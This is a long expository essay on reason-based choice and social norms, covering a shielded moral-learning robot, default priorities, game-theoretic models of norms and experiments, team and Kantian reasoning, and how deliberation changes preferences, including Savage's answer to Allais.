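Suppose the agent has learned to wait when someone is on the bridge and to rescue anyone who is drowning, but has no priority between the two. A person is in the water, and someone else is on the bridge, blocking the way. The module happens to pick waiting, so the shield removes the move towards the bridge. A "moral judge", either a person or a program, then tells the agent that it should have gone to the rescue because someone was drowning. The agent would add a default for this if it had none, but it already has one, so it only ranks rescuing above waiting.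 Next time, it goes to the rescue.

This rule of learning is cruder than the common law. The agent ranks the judge's default above every default in the scenario it acted on, including any that didn't conflict with a rescue. It also can't distinguish cases unless someone has given it labels for the differences. If "a person is on the bridge" is its only label for both one person and three people on the bridge, then after one correction it will rank rescuing one person above waiting for three people on the bridge.

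Contradictory feedback does more damage. Suppose that after the agent has learned to put rescuing first, a second judge tells it it should have waited. The agent now ranks each default above the other. When they clash, each defeats the other and neither is binding, so the only stable scenario is the empty one and the shield permits every move. More criticism won't repair the order, because the agent ranks the judge's default only above the defaults the agent acted on, and here it acted on none. Baum and colleagues left inconsistent feedback to future work and planned to use an automatic judge that never contradicts itself.

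They also left the testing for later. Dargasz (2025) built the first working version in a master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. A shield prevents the robot from pushing people off the bridge, and a separately trained neural network carries out rescues. In initial tests, the robot learned its reasons and priorities from feedback and acted on the obligations it derived from them. The judge was again a program with fixed rules. The tests are therefore evidence that the robot can recover rules that somebody has already written down, but they don't show how it would cope with human judges, who disagree and change their minds.

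Dargasz also compared the robot with agents trained by a popular alternative method, in which designers add a reward for moral behaviour to the reward for the task. Baum and colleagues object that this method requires a number for the moral quality of every act, and that the trained agent can give no reason for its acts except its estimate of the reward. Their agent can cite the default it acted on, for example that it went to the river because someone was drowning. This is an advantage over a trained network, but a smaller one over an explicit list of weights, which people can also read. When the module has picked a scenario at random, the agent can justify either course but not its choice between them.

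### What priorities leave out

Unlike weights, priorities can't be added together. In Nair's toll-bridge example, the meal and the film together were worth the trip, though neither was alone. If the toll has priority over each of them, it defeats both defaults and the agent stays at home. A modeller can add a third default for the meal and the film together and give it a high priority, but then has to do the same for every combination that matters. Nair and Horty know of no successful account of how to derive these priorities from those of the individual defaults. Reasons can also interfere with one another, as heat and rain did for the runner.

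Defaults also deal poorly with uncertainty. In one of Horty's examples, a woman wants to put down a deposit on a yacht, but she will lose the deposit unless she inherits half a million dollars. Each of her parents has that much. Her brother says that their father is leaving his money to the brother and their mother is leaving hers to the woman. Her sister says that their mother is leaving her money to the sister and their father is leaving his to the woman. Both siblings are usually reliable. There are two stable scenarios, one for each sibling's story, and the woman inherits half a million dollars in both.

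Many logicians would let her conclude that the money is coming. Horty hesitates because the stories contradict each other, so at least one is false and both may be. If she thought there was a 20 per cent chance that both were false, she could weigh the yacht against the risk to her deposit. But the default theory contains no such number, and Horty's account has no connection to probability. He and Nair think probability is less appropriate for norms than for evidence.

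The robot needs probabilities even when it is reasoning about norms. Dargasz suggests that it may be justified in pushing someone off the bridge to reach a person who is drowning. That surely depends on how likely the robot is to reach the drowning person in time, and on whether it can then save the person it pushed. A fixed priority for rescues takes neither into account. Dargasz treats this neglect of consequences and their probabilities as a weakness of the framework, and proposes using expected outcomes to set the priorities. The robot would then have to weigh the outcomes before ranking its reasons.

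## Norms in games

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen criticised the assumption that people pursue their own interest in everything they do. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he found this assumption in the work of Francis Edgeworth, who considered self-interest the first principle of economics. Sen also distinguished two motives for putting other people first, sympathy and commitment, which he thought economists conflated. Someone acts from sympathy if another person's welfare affects her own, so that helping him also makes her better off. She acts from commitment if she chooses something she expects to leave her worse off than an available alternative.

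In one of Sen's stories, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is angry when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken. When the first says the small one, the second asks why he is complaining, since that's the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he has lost nothing. But his anger suggests he would have taken it out of commitment to a rule of politeness, which he expected the other boy to follow too.

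Sen concluded that a single ranking describes such a person too poorly. He proposed metarankings, which rank the preference rankings that someone might act on. The first boy might rank "good manners, then size" above "size alone". The philosopher Philip Pettit accepts that other people's aims can change someone's goals, but he finds it hard to see how she could act deliberately without a goal of her own. Some game theorists write the norm into a player's goals, and some change the way she reasons. Others change neither and use norms to explain which of several stable outcomes people reach.

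### A promise in the payoffs

Suppose Nia and Tom meet on a train, promise to post each other a guidebook, and will never meet again. Each can post the book or keep it. The table gives Nia's payoff first, then Tom's.

| | Tom posts | Tom keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nia posts | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Nia keeps | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Nia and Tom each get more by keeping their own book, whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only her own. The only equilibrium here is for both to keep their books, although both would be better off if both posted them, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

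Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, adds a norm to each player's utility. For two players, her function amounts to

> Uᵢ = πᵢ − kᵢ × L,

where πᵢ is player i's payoff from the table and kᵢ, which is zero or more, is her sensitivity to the norm. L is the loss that a breach of the norm causes to the other player, compared with what he would have had if the offender had complied. The norm here is to post your book if the other person posts his. If both keep their books, neither breaks it, and L is zero.

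If Nia keeps her book while Tom posts his, he gets 0 instead of 3, so L is 3 and her utility is 5 − 3k. She prefers to post if 3 > 5 − 3k, that is, if k > 2/3. When this holds for both of them, posting becomes an equilibrium. Keeping remains one too, because a player who posts alone gets nothing and also minds being the victim. With k = 1 for both, the game becomes:

| | Tom posts | Tom keeps |
|---|---|---|
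| Nia posts | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| Nia keeps | 2, −3 | 1, 1 |

Nia's choice now depends on what she expects of Tom. If he posts with probability p, she should post only if p is at least (1 + 3k)/(6k − 1). This is 80 per cent when k is 1 and about 64 per cent when k is 2, and it never falls to a half however much she cares about the norm. (Bicchieri gives a threshold of one half for a similar game, but the payoffs she uses imply five sevenths.)

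A dislike of unequal payoffs could also turn the dilemma into this kind of game. In the model Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, Nia loses α for every point she is behind Tom and β for every point she is ahead. If she keeps her book and Tom posts his, she is 5 points ahead, and her utility is 5 − 5β. She therefore prefers to post when he does if β > 2/5, and again both posting and both keeping are equilibria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) objects that such models can't account for conditional preferences, such as keeping a shared bathroom clean if your flatmates do. Beliefs don't appear in Fehr and Schmidt's utility function, but the choices that follow from it still depend on them, since Nia will post only if she thinks Tom is likely enough to post. Cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma therefore can't show whether a player is following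 a norm or dislikes inequality.

### What the others do and what they think you should do

On Bicchieri's definition, a rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know that it applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation. They must also believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, which is a normative expectation. (For some people, the second condition holds only if the others may also reward or punish them.)

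These conditions separate norms from habits and from moral convictions. People brush their teeth whether or not they expect others to, and someone who thinks lying is wrong may tell the truth even when everyone else lies. But an employee would be unlikely to ask for a salary based on her education if she expected everyone else to go by seniority. Bicchieri also uses expectations to explain why people follow norms they dislike. A woman who doesn't want to wear a veil may see other women wearing one, take this as a sign of religious conviction, and conclude that they expect her to wear one too. If many women are in this position, they all wear veils, and nobody can tell from their choices that they would rather not.

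A norm can exist even when nobody complies with it. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, mended their roofs at night so that no neighbour could help and put them in his debt. He also reported that they hunted alone to avoid having to share. These precautions make sense only if the norm of returning favours was still in force.

Experiments support the claim that norm-following depends on expectations, but not all of them favour a norm over a taste for equality. Cooperation in repeated games often starts high and collapses once players notice that others are taking advantage of them, and both models predict this. In a 2010 experiment by Xiao and Bicchieri, an investor could send money to a trustee, who could send some back. Most trustees returned something when the two had started with equal amounts, but most returned nothing when the investor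 had started with twice as much, so that returning money would have left the trustee poorer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that people faced with two principles, here equality and reciprocity, choose the one that suits them. Fehr and Schmidt's model explains the result more simply, because in both cases the trustees moved towards equal payoffs or stayed there.

A 2009 experiment by Bicchieri and Xiao is harder to explain with that model. It used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money with another, who has no say. Some dictators learned whether most earlier participants had been generous or selfish. Others learned whether most earlier participants thought people ought to be generous or selfish. Both kinds of information changed how much dictators gave, although neither changed anybody's payoffs. When dictators received both kinds and the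 two conflicted, only the information about what people had done affected how much they gave.

Bicchieri calls her theory a "rational reconstruction" and doesn't suppose that people work out their utilities before keeping a promise. They often follow a norm automatically and become aware of their expectations only when someone fails to meet them. The parameter k also doesn't specify which norm applies. Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, describe an extension in which a player assigns probabilities to what different rules, such as equality or efficiency, would recommend, but the modeller still has to supply the list of rules.

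### Asking 199 people about ten dollars

An observer could learn the polite guest's norm by asking someone else who knows it, without watching him choose. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber (2013) asked 199 people about social norms and paid them for matching one another's answers.

Krupka and Weber's raters read about two versions of the dictator game. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and the recipient with nothing, and the dictator can give away any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both versions allow the same final divisions. Each rater saw one version and judged every option on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". She earned a bonus if her rating of a randomly chosen option matched the most common rating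 in her session, which gave her a reason to report what she thought others would say rather than her own opinion. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

| Final division (dictator, recipient) | Average rating, standard | Average rating, bully |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The raters thought taking money was worse than withholding it, especially when the dictator left the recipient with a little. Krupka and Weber therefore predicted that in the bully version more dictators would divide the money equally, and more of the rest would keep everything.

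They then had 106 other students play one version or the other for real money, putting notes into envelopes out of others' sight. Excluding the nine who gave away more than half, 17 per cent of dictators divided the money equally in the standard version and 37 per cent in the bully version. Among those who left the recipient with less than half, 40 per cent kept everything in the standard version and 52 per cent in the bully version.

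To see how much the ratings mattered, Krupka and Weber estimated a utility function in which each dollar adds 0.656 and each point of appropriateness adds 1.858. In the standard version, keeping everything has a utility of 5.07 and dividing equally has a utility of 4.90. In the bully version, the utilities are 4.89 and 5.01, so dividing equally becomes the better option even though the payoffs are the same. With these weights, a dictator would give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

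They describe this willingness to pay as fairly constant across experiments. When they applied their method to an experiment by Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber, they got $5.68. For one by John List, they got only $2.67, though with a large margin of error.

Fehr and Schmidt's model can't explain the difference between the standard and bully versions, because its utilities depend only on who ends up with what. A defender could redescribe the outcomes and add a dislike of taking, and the model would then fit the choices. But Krupka and Weber could identify which difference mattered without looking at the dictators' choices, because their ratings came from people who never played the game.

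Lazear and his colleagues let dictators leave with $10 without the recipient ever learning that there had been a game. Average sharing fell by about half. Keeping $10 after choosing to play had an average rating of −0.82, compared with −0.07 for leaving quietly. Again the final payoffs are the same, so a taste for equality alone can't explain the difference. But a norm isn't needed to explain this result either, because dictators may care what recipients think of them, and recipients who don't know about the game can't think badly of them for leaving.

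Two studies tested whether the ratings reflect a norm or something else. In a follow-up with the same main title, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) checked whether people judge whatever suits their role, and got stable ratings from dictators, recipients and people with nothing at stake. Raters could also match one another by relying on some feature of the question that merely stands out. Francesco Fallucchi and Daniele Nosenzo tested this with more than 3,000 participants in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms* (2022), and found that the method holds up well when opinion about what is appropriate is clear.

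### A red light with nobody else on the road

Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov tested how sensitive people are to norms outside any game. In *Norms Make Preferences Social* (2016), each participant moved a figure across a computer screen past five red lights. The rule in the instructions was to wait for green. Waiting took five seconds at each light and cost eight cents a second, so obeying cost about $2. Participants were free to walk on, and their choice did not affect anyone else's earnings.

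Kimbrough and Vostroknutov then sorted participants into groups by how long they had waited, without telling them, and had them play a repeated game in which they could contribute to a common fund. Groups that had waited longer kept up their contributions better than groups that had waited less. People who followed the rule also gave more in the dictator game and returned more as trustees in the trust game.

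Concern for other people's payoffs can't explain the waiting, because there were no other people. A model of such concern also gives no reason to expect that people who wait at an imaginary light will be generous with real money. But the experimenter had announced the rule, and participants who like to please an experimenter may both wait and give. The experiment shows that a common disposition probably affects behavior in both tasks, but not that this disposition is respect for norms in general.

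*Why People Follow Rules* (2025), by Simon Gächter, Lucas Molleman and Daniele Nosenzo, reports a much larger series of online experiments with 14,034 participants. Between 55 and 70 per cent followed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, although they acted alone and anonymously and breaking it would have hurt nobody. Gächter and his colleagues attribute this partly to social expectations and partly to an intrinsic respect for rules. Intrinsic respect doesn't fit Bicchieri's definition of a social norm, which makes the preference to comply conditional on expectations about others. It is closer to Sen's commitment, since these people paid to do what they thought they should.

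### A light that both drivers can see

Suppose two drivers reach a crossing at the same time. If one goes and the other waits, the driver who goes gets a payoff of 2 and the one who waits gets 1. If both wait, each gets 0, and if both go, they crash and each gets −10. There are two equilibria in which one driver goes and the other waits, but neither driver can tell which of them should go. If they have to guess, the only equilibrium in which they use the same strategy has each going with probability 2/13, for an expected payoff of about 0.15 each.

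A traffic light can coordinate the drivers by showing green to one and red to the other, with each driver equally likely to get green. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so she does better by waiting, while a driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so she does better by going. Each driver now has an expected payoff of 1.5, and neither needs a preference for obeying traffic rules. This is an example of a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of signals that every player does best to follow if the others follow theirs. The mathematician Robert Aumann, who also developed the theory of incomplete preferences, introduced the concept in 1974.

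The economist Herbert Gintis argued in *The Bounds of Reason* (2009) that social norms work as signals of this kind. He called a norm a choreographer because people learn from it which part to play. The philosopher Francesco Guala has a similar view of institutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats them as rules for how to act, combined with incentives to follow those rules as long as others do.

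On this view, a norm adds something that no player's utility function contains. British and French drivers may have the same preferences about crashes and delays, but they drive on different sides of the road. The standard theory can describe each driver, since it allows beliefs as well as utilities, and drivers in the two countries expect oncoming traffic on different sides. But a shared norm explains how millions of people came to have matching beliefs, which the standard theory doesn't.

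But a signal can't make Nia post her guidebook. She gets a higher payoff by keeping it, whatever she expects Tom to do, so no correlated equilibrium of their game includes posting. Posting can be part of an equilibrium if the game is repeated. Suppose they swap books every month, and after each swap there is a probability δ of another. If Tom posts until Nia first cheats him and then never posts again, she can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ) by always posting, and 5 + δ/(1 − δ) by keeping her book from now on. Always posting is at least as good for her if δ is at least one half. Never posting is still an equilibrium too, and a norm can settle which of the two they play.

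The same reasoning explains how bad norms last, because nobody gains by abandoning an equilibrium alone, even one that everybody dislikes. The reasoning explains much less about why people keep promises to strangers they will never meet again. Gintis answered that people are disposed to follow norms even at some personal loss, but this makes the norm part of the payoffs again.

### "What should we do?"

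In the game Hi-Lo, two people each choose High or Low without talking. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. Almost anyone would choose High, but standard theory doesn't imply that they should. A player does best by matching the choice they expect from the other, so High-High and Low-Low are both equilibria, and each player's expectation depends on the other's.

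Changing what the players care about doesn't solve the problem in Hi-Lo. If they want to maximise the sum of their payoffs, every payoff doubles and the problem remains. If they dislike inequality, nothing changes, because their payoffs are always equal. Hi-Lo is therefore a much harder case than the prisoner's dilemma for the view that norms and social preferences are terms in a utility function.

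Michael Bacharach, in *Beyond Individual Choice* (2006), and the economist Robert Sugden argued that the players use team reasoning. Each player asks, "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what I expect of you?" She compares the four combinations of choices, sees that the pair does best if both choose High, and does her part. She does not have to guess what the other player will do, because a team has only one decision to make.

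When interests conflict, what team members should do depends on the team's goal. If the goal is the largest total, Nia should post her guidebook even when she is sure that Tom will keep his, because 0 + 5 is more than 1 + 1. Bacharach allowed for the chance that some people don't think as team members, but this doesn't protect Nia, since posting raises the total whatever Tom does. In Sugden's account, team members instead look for a plan that benefits each of them, and play their parts when they can be confident that the others will play theirs. Nia therefore keeps her guidebook if she expects Tom to keep his.

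Hi-Lo can also be explained without team reasoning. Suppose a player expects the other to choose at random. High then has an expected payoff of 1 and Low one of 0.5, so she chooses High. A player who expects the other to reason like this also chooses High. Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden compared this kind of explanation with team reasoning in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), using other games in which players try to match each other's choices. One of their two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported the rival theory. They concluded that how people reason depends on the context. These results suggest that people can reason as a team, but not that they usually do.

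### "What if everybody did that?"

In John Roemer's theory of cooperation, set out in *How We Cooperate* (2019), each person chooses the action that she would like everyone to take. Suppose two neighbours fish the same lake, and each one's hourly catch in kilos is 12 minus their combined hours of fishing. In the Nash equilibrium, each fishes for 4 hours and catches 16 kilos. If each instead fishes for as long as she would like both of them to fish, each fishes for 3 hours and catches 18 kilos. Neither needs to care about the other's catch or think of the two of them as a team.

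Roemer calls this Kantian reasoning, after Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will for everyone. It depends on others reasoning the same way, because someone whose neighbour stops after 3 hours could fish for 4½ and catch 20.25 kilos, leaving the neighbour with 13.5. The simple version also assumes that people are in similar positions, since a pensioner and a trawler captain shouldn't fish for the same number of hours. When people's positions differ, Roemer has each person ask whether she would like everyone to increase or reduce their effort by the same proportion.

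Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned this idea back into a utility function. Their agent gives weight κ to the payoff she would get if the other person acted as she does, and weight 1 − κ to the payoff she actually gets. If Tom posts his guidebook, Nia gets 3 by posting and 5 − 4κ by keeping hers, so she posts if κ is more than one half. If Tom keeps his, she gets 3κ by posting and 1 by keeping, so she posts if κ is more than one third. With κ above one half, she posts whatever she expects Tom to do, unlike a player who follows Bicchieri's norm or dislikes inequality.

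The collapse of cooperation in repeated games suggests that few people are steadfast Kantians. But people may combine Kantian morality with other motives. In *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions* (2024), Boris van Leeuwen and Alger estimated the motives of participants in several social dilemmas and found that both social preferences and Kantian morality help to explain how people play.

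Sydney Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied moral judgments of this kind in *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (2020). In their main story, a new hook catches far more fish. The fish can survive if a few people use it, but they will die out if many do. One man decides to use it. The researchers varied how many other people would like to use it, and participants thought his decision less acceptable when many would than when few would, even though one man's hook is harmless either way. Children between four and eleven showed a similar pattern of judgments.

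In the model that Levine and her colleagues fitted to these judgments, people compare a world in which everyone who wants to do something does it with a world in which nobody does. This avoids an old objection to the question "What if everybody did that?", which is that it would rule out becoming a dentist, since there would be no food if everybody became one. The model allows it because hardly anybody wants to be a dentist. Similarly, if the lake can support three new hooks and only two people want them, both may use them.

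Ordinary social preferences don't predict this result, because someone who cares only about how the man's own fishing affects his neighbours has no reason to judge the two cases differently. A person might still fear that the man would set a bad example, but to that extent she is predicting consequences, not universalising. The people making these judgments also had no hook and nothing to lose, so their answers are better evidence of how people recognise that an act would be wrong than of whether they would refrain from it themselves.

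### What we would have agreed

Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed in *Virtual Bargaining* (2014) that people who can't talk to each other imagine what they would agree on if they could. If the answer is obvious to both and neither would gain much by breaking the agreement, they act as though they had made it. In Hi-Lo, they would plainly agree on High.

An experiment that Misyak and Chater ran with Takao Noguchi in 2016 shows how quickly people can reach unspoken agreements. One player knew which boxes held bananas and which held scorpions, and could help the other only by marking boxes with tokens. With three boxes and one token, it is more useful to mark the banana if there is only one, but the scorpion if there are two bananas. Players managed to switch the meaning of a token from "open this" to "leave this alone" from one round to the next, without discussing it. A fixed convention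 can't explain this, nor can kindness, since both players already wanted the same thing.

However, team reasoning would explain it equally well, because a team would choose the same code. The theories differ when interests conflict, because a team needs a common goal, while bargainers need only terms that each would accept. Virtual bargaining therefore applies more widely, but it is less appealing as an account of what norms ought to be, because someone who can easily walk away usually gets better terms in a real agreement and may have the same advantage in an imagined one.

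A moral theory is contractualist if it bases right and wrong on what people would or could reasonably agree to. Edelman and colleagues list contractualist models among the existing thick models. Levine, Chater and others have found some support for virtual bargaining in moral judgments. They asked participants whether someone may damage a neighbour's property without permission when a stranger offers money for the damage and there is no time to ask the neighbour. Participants found this more acceptable when the sum was large and the damage small, which is when the neighbour would probably have agreed. However, participants concerned with total benefit would judge these cases in much the same way. A sharper test would use a neighbour known to love an old mailbox, who would refuse any sum for it.

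## How deliberation changes preferences

Nia's sister asked her how she would feel afterwards about the photographs of their grandfather's birthday. Nia already knew the date and who would be there, so the question gave her no new information. If it still turned her against Bangkok, standard decision theory cannot explain the change, because in that theory a conversation can change only beliefs.

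Dietrich and List therefore separate two kinds of deliberation, both of which can occur in a single conversation. In information-based deliberation, a person revises her beliefs. If Nia learns that a strike will probably ground her flight, she may give up her trip to Bangkok even though she values a week there as much as before. In reason-based deliberation, different reasons come to motivate her, and this changes her preferences between the outcomes themselves.

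Let W be "it is warm", which is true of Bangkok, and let F be "the whole family is there", which is true of Cardiff. Suppose Nia's weighing relation is {W, F} > {F} > {W} > ∅.

| Reasons that move her | True of Bangkok | True of Cardiff | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | {W} | ∅ | Bangkok |
| W and F | {W} | {F} | Cardiff |

The facts and the weighing relation are the same in both rows. Her sister's question only added F to the reasons that move her.

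Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, extend the idea to features that come in degrees. If S is the set of dimensions that move the agent, and vⱼ gives the value she sees in an option's position on dimension j, then

> u_S(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ) for all j in S.

The functions vⱼ stay fixed while S changes. Suppose an SUV scores 8 for convenience and 2 for fuel economy, and a small car scores 5 and 7. A buyer who cares only about convenience prefers the SUV, by 8 to 5. Once she also cares about fuel economy, she prefers the small car, by a total of 12 to 10.

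Dietrich and List think something like this happened when climate change became a political issue and small cars came into fashion, since everyone already knew that SUVs burned a lot of fuel. But petrol prices also rose, and they only presume that this doesn't explain the whole change. They explain part of the realignment of American voters in the same way. Income and class strongly predicted votes in 1960, but by 2000 racial and social issues had displaced them, and several states had switched parties. The parties may also have moved, so this case doesn't show how much the change in salient issues contributed.

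### Could it be new information after all?

A defender of fixed preferences can reply that Nia learned how much she would regret missing the party. On this view, "a week in Bangkok" was always a lottery over more specific outcomes, some with regret and some without, and her sister's question raised the probability of regret.

Dietrich and List accept that this account works for some cases, but they object that it requires learning to follow the rules of probability. Nia must already have given some probability to every outcome that later matters to her, so she can't have been unaware of any of them. The account also fits poorly with cases where a reason stops motivating someone. A person who becomes rich may stop caring about what matters to the poor, even though he remembers every fact about poverty that he knew before.

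The third case is a man fighting an addiction to alcohol, who stays out of a bar because he foresees that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. If his preferences could change only in response to new information, he would have nothing to fear from going in. But Gul and Pesendorfer's model of temptation can represent him with fixed preferences, because it assigns utilities to whole menus of options. His case therefore counts against explaining the change as learning, but not against utility functions in general.

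Reasons can also start to move people without any deliberation. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, a businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and the model doesn't require him to have reasoned his way into it. Conversation can still contribute by teaching someone a new distinction, or through a survivor's story that makes her grasp what a war involves, but neither requires her to judge that the war bears on her decision. Dietrich and List think that, of their three accounts of motivation, the one based on attention best accommodates such judgments. Nia can ask herself whether the birthday is a genuine reason and, if she thinks it is, keep it in mind when she chooses.

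### Arguing about reasons or about weights

Two people who know the same facts and still disagree may differ in their reasons or in how they weigh them, like the two who ranked the health-care systems differently. The standard theory can only combine their preferences, for instance by a vote. But if they differ in their reasons, they can first argue about which reasons should count. Political philosophers have the same kind of argument when they debate which reasons citizens may use to justify laws to one another.

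Moral philosophers often argue about weights as well. Dietrich and List leave open whether such arguments can change a weighing relation, but a change of weights should affect other choices differently from a change of reasons. Suppose warmth and family both motivate Nia, and she initially ranks {W} above {F}. After a long talk, she prefers Cardiff. If the talk reversed the weights, she should also choose family over warmth at New Year. If it only made her care that her grandfather turns eighty once, she should still choose warmth then, because that new reason applies to neither New Year trip.

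### Savage reconsiders

Leonard Savage presented the axioms of his theory of decision under uncertainty at a symposium in Paris in May 1952. Over lunch, the economist Maurice Allais asked him to make two choices.

| Choice | Gamble | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | – | 100% | – |
| First | 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second | 3 | – | 11% | 89% |
| Second | 4 | 10% | – | 90% |

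Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Many people do, and the pattern is now called the Allais paradox, because no utility function fits it. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

> u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2,500,000) + 0.89 × u($500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.1 × u($2,500,000). The second preference requires exactly the opposite.

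Savage's reply, published in 1954, was to imagine a lottery with a hundred tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In both choices, his decision makes no difference if one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up. If one of the first eleven comes up, the two choices are identical. So he asked himself whether he would give up $500,000 for a 10-to-1 chance of $2,500,000. He found he wouldn't, and decided he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all.

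Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, analyse this change of mind with John Broome's theory of reasoning. For Broome, someone reasons when she calls some of her attitudes to mind and forms a new one from them by following a rule that seems right to her. The attitudes may be beliefs, intentions or preferences. Savage's reasoning then runs:

> If one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, I'd rather have Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.
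> If none of them comes up, I'd just as soon have Gamble 3 as Gamble 4.
> One of them might come up.
> So I'd rather have Gamble 3 than Gamble 4.

Savage's premises are about gambles and don't mention any axiom. He didn't argue that he would adopt a certain preference because rationality required it. Broome doubts that people can usually reason that way. Someone may believe that rationality requires her to prefer x to y but have no rule for reasoning from this belief to the preference.

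### What reasoning can't remove

Savage now preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4, but he also still had the opposite preference he had formed at lunch. On Broome's account, reasoning creates attitudes but never deletes them, so something else had to remove the old preference. Savage described a similar experience with cyclical preferences. They made him as uncomfortable as noticing a contradiction among his beliefs, and when he looked at them side by side, he found that at least one had disappeared.

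Staras (2019), in *The Relationship Between Rationality and Reasoning in Rational Choice and Behavioural Economics*, worked out which requirements of rational choice a person can meet by reasoning alone. Transitivity is a closedness requirement, meaning that anyone who has certain attitudes must also have a further one, and reasoning can always produce it. To meet a consistency requirement, such as not preferring both x to y and y to x, a person must lack some attitude, and reasoning can't bring that about.

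Completeness is hard to achieve through reasoning. Nia has no preference between teaching and law. A rule of reasoning has to start from attitudes she has, not from the lack of one, so a rule that gave her a preference for teaching would do so even if she already preferred law. Staras proves that reasoning can usually complete a person's preferences only if it also creates inconsistencies. *Abstract rationality* studies the same three conditions for attitudes in general, including beliefs, values and intentions.

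Savage thought he had "corrected an error", and he compared himself to a man buying a car for $2,134.56. The man is tempted to add a radio, which brings the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that he would never pay $93.85 for a radio if he already had the car.

But Savage doesn't explain why the second way of looking at the radio is the right one. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that both cases depend on how the presentation leads people to compare the options. When Allais stated the odds, a 90 per cent chance of nothing looked much like an 89 per cent chance. The tickets instead draw attention to the difference between a small risk of nothing and no risk at all. Savage could also have made his preferences consistent by keeping Gamble 4 and switching to Gamble 2.

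Economists who want to help people by correcting their mistakes often assume that slow, conscious thinking would repair the errors of quick, automatic thinking and reveal what people really want. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage became consistent by his own standards, partly through automatic processes. They argue that his example doesn't tell an economist which of another person's conflicting preferences is the mistake.

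### Do other people follow Savage?

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had ordinary participants make Allais's choices, then gave them written arguments for and against Savage's principle. Few of those who had violated the principle changed their choices.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck got a different result in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022). They first asked participants, with money at stake, which of several axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke an axiom they had selected. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom.

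The two results are compatible because Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants had already endorsed the rule they broke, whereas Slovic and Tversky's had to decide whether to accept it. People who revised their choices may have done so just because they wanted to obey a rule, not because they repeated Savage's reasoning about the gambles. Broome allows that wanting to obey a rule could change a mere disposition to choose something, which resembles an intention, even if it could not change a desire or a judgment that one option is better.

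### Preferences that build up over time

Broome's theory describes steps of reasoning but not how long they take or when they stop. Decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes a preference that grows and shrinks as attention moves from one feature to another. For two options, let P(t) be the lead of the first over the second after t moments of thought. A simple version of the update equation is

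> P(t + 1) = s × P(t) + V(t + 1),

where V is the difference between the options on the feature that has the person's attention at that moment, and s, between 0 and 1, is the share of the earlier lead that persists. She chooses as soon as the lead in either direction reaches a threshold.

Suppose a thought about her family moves Nia 3 points towards Cardiff, a thought about the weather moves her 2 points towards Bangkok, s is 0.9 and the threshold is 5. Two thoughts about her family in a row take P to 3 and then to 0.9 × 3 + 3 = 5.7, and she books Cardiff. Three thoughts about the weather in a row take P to −2, −3.8 and −5.42, and she books Bangkok. If each thought is equally likely to be about either, she chooses Cardiff more often than not. But if the travel agent is about to close and her threshold falls to 2, she books after her first thought, so each city has an even chance.

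The theory thus gives probabilities, whereas Dietrich and List's model gives one ranking for each set of motivating reasons. The theory can explain why a person chooses differently on different days, or under time pressure, without any change in what she knows or how much each feature matters to her. Later versions for three or more options let the options inhibit one another and can produce the decoy effect.

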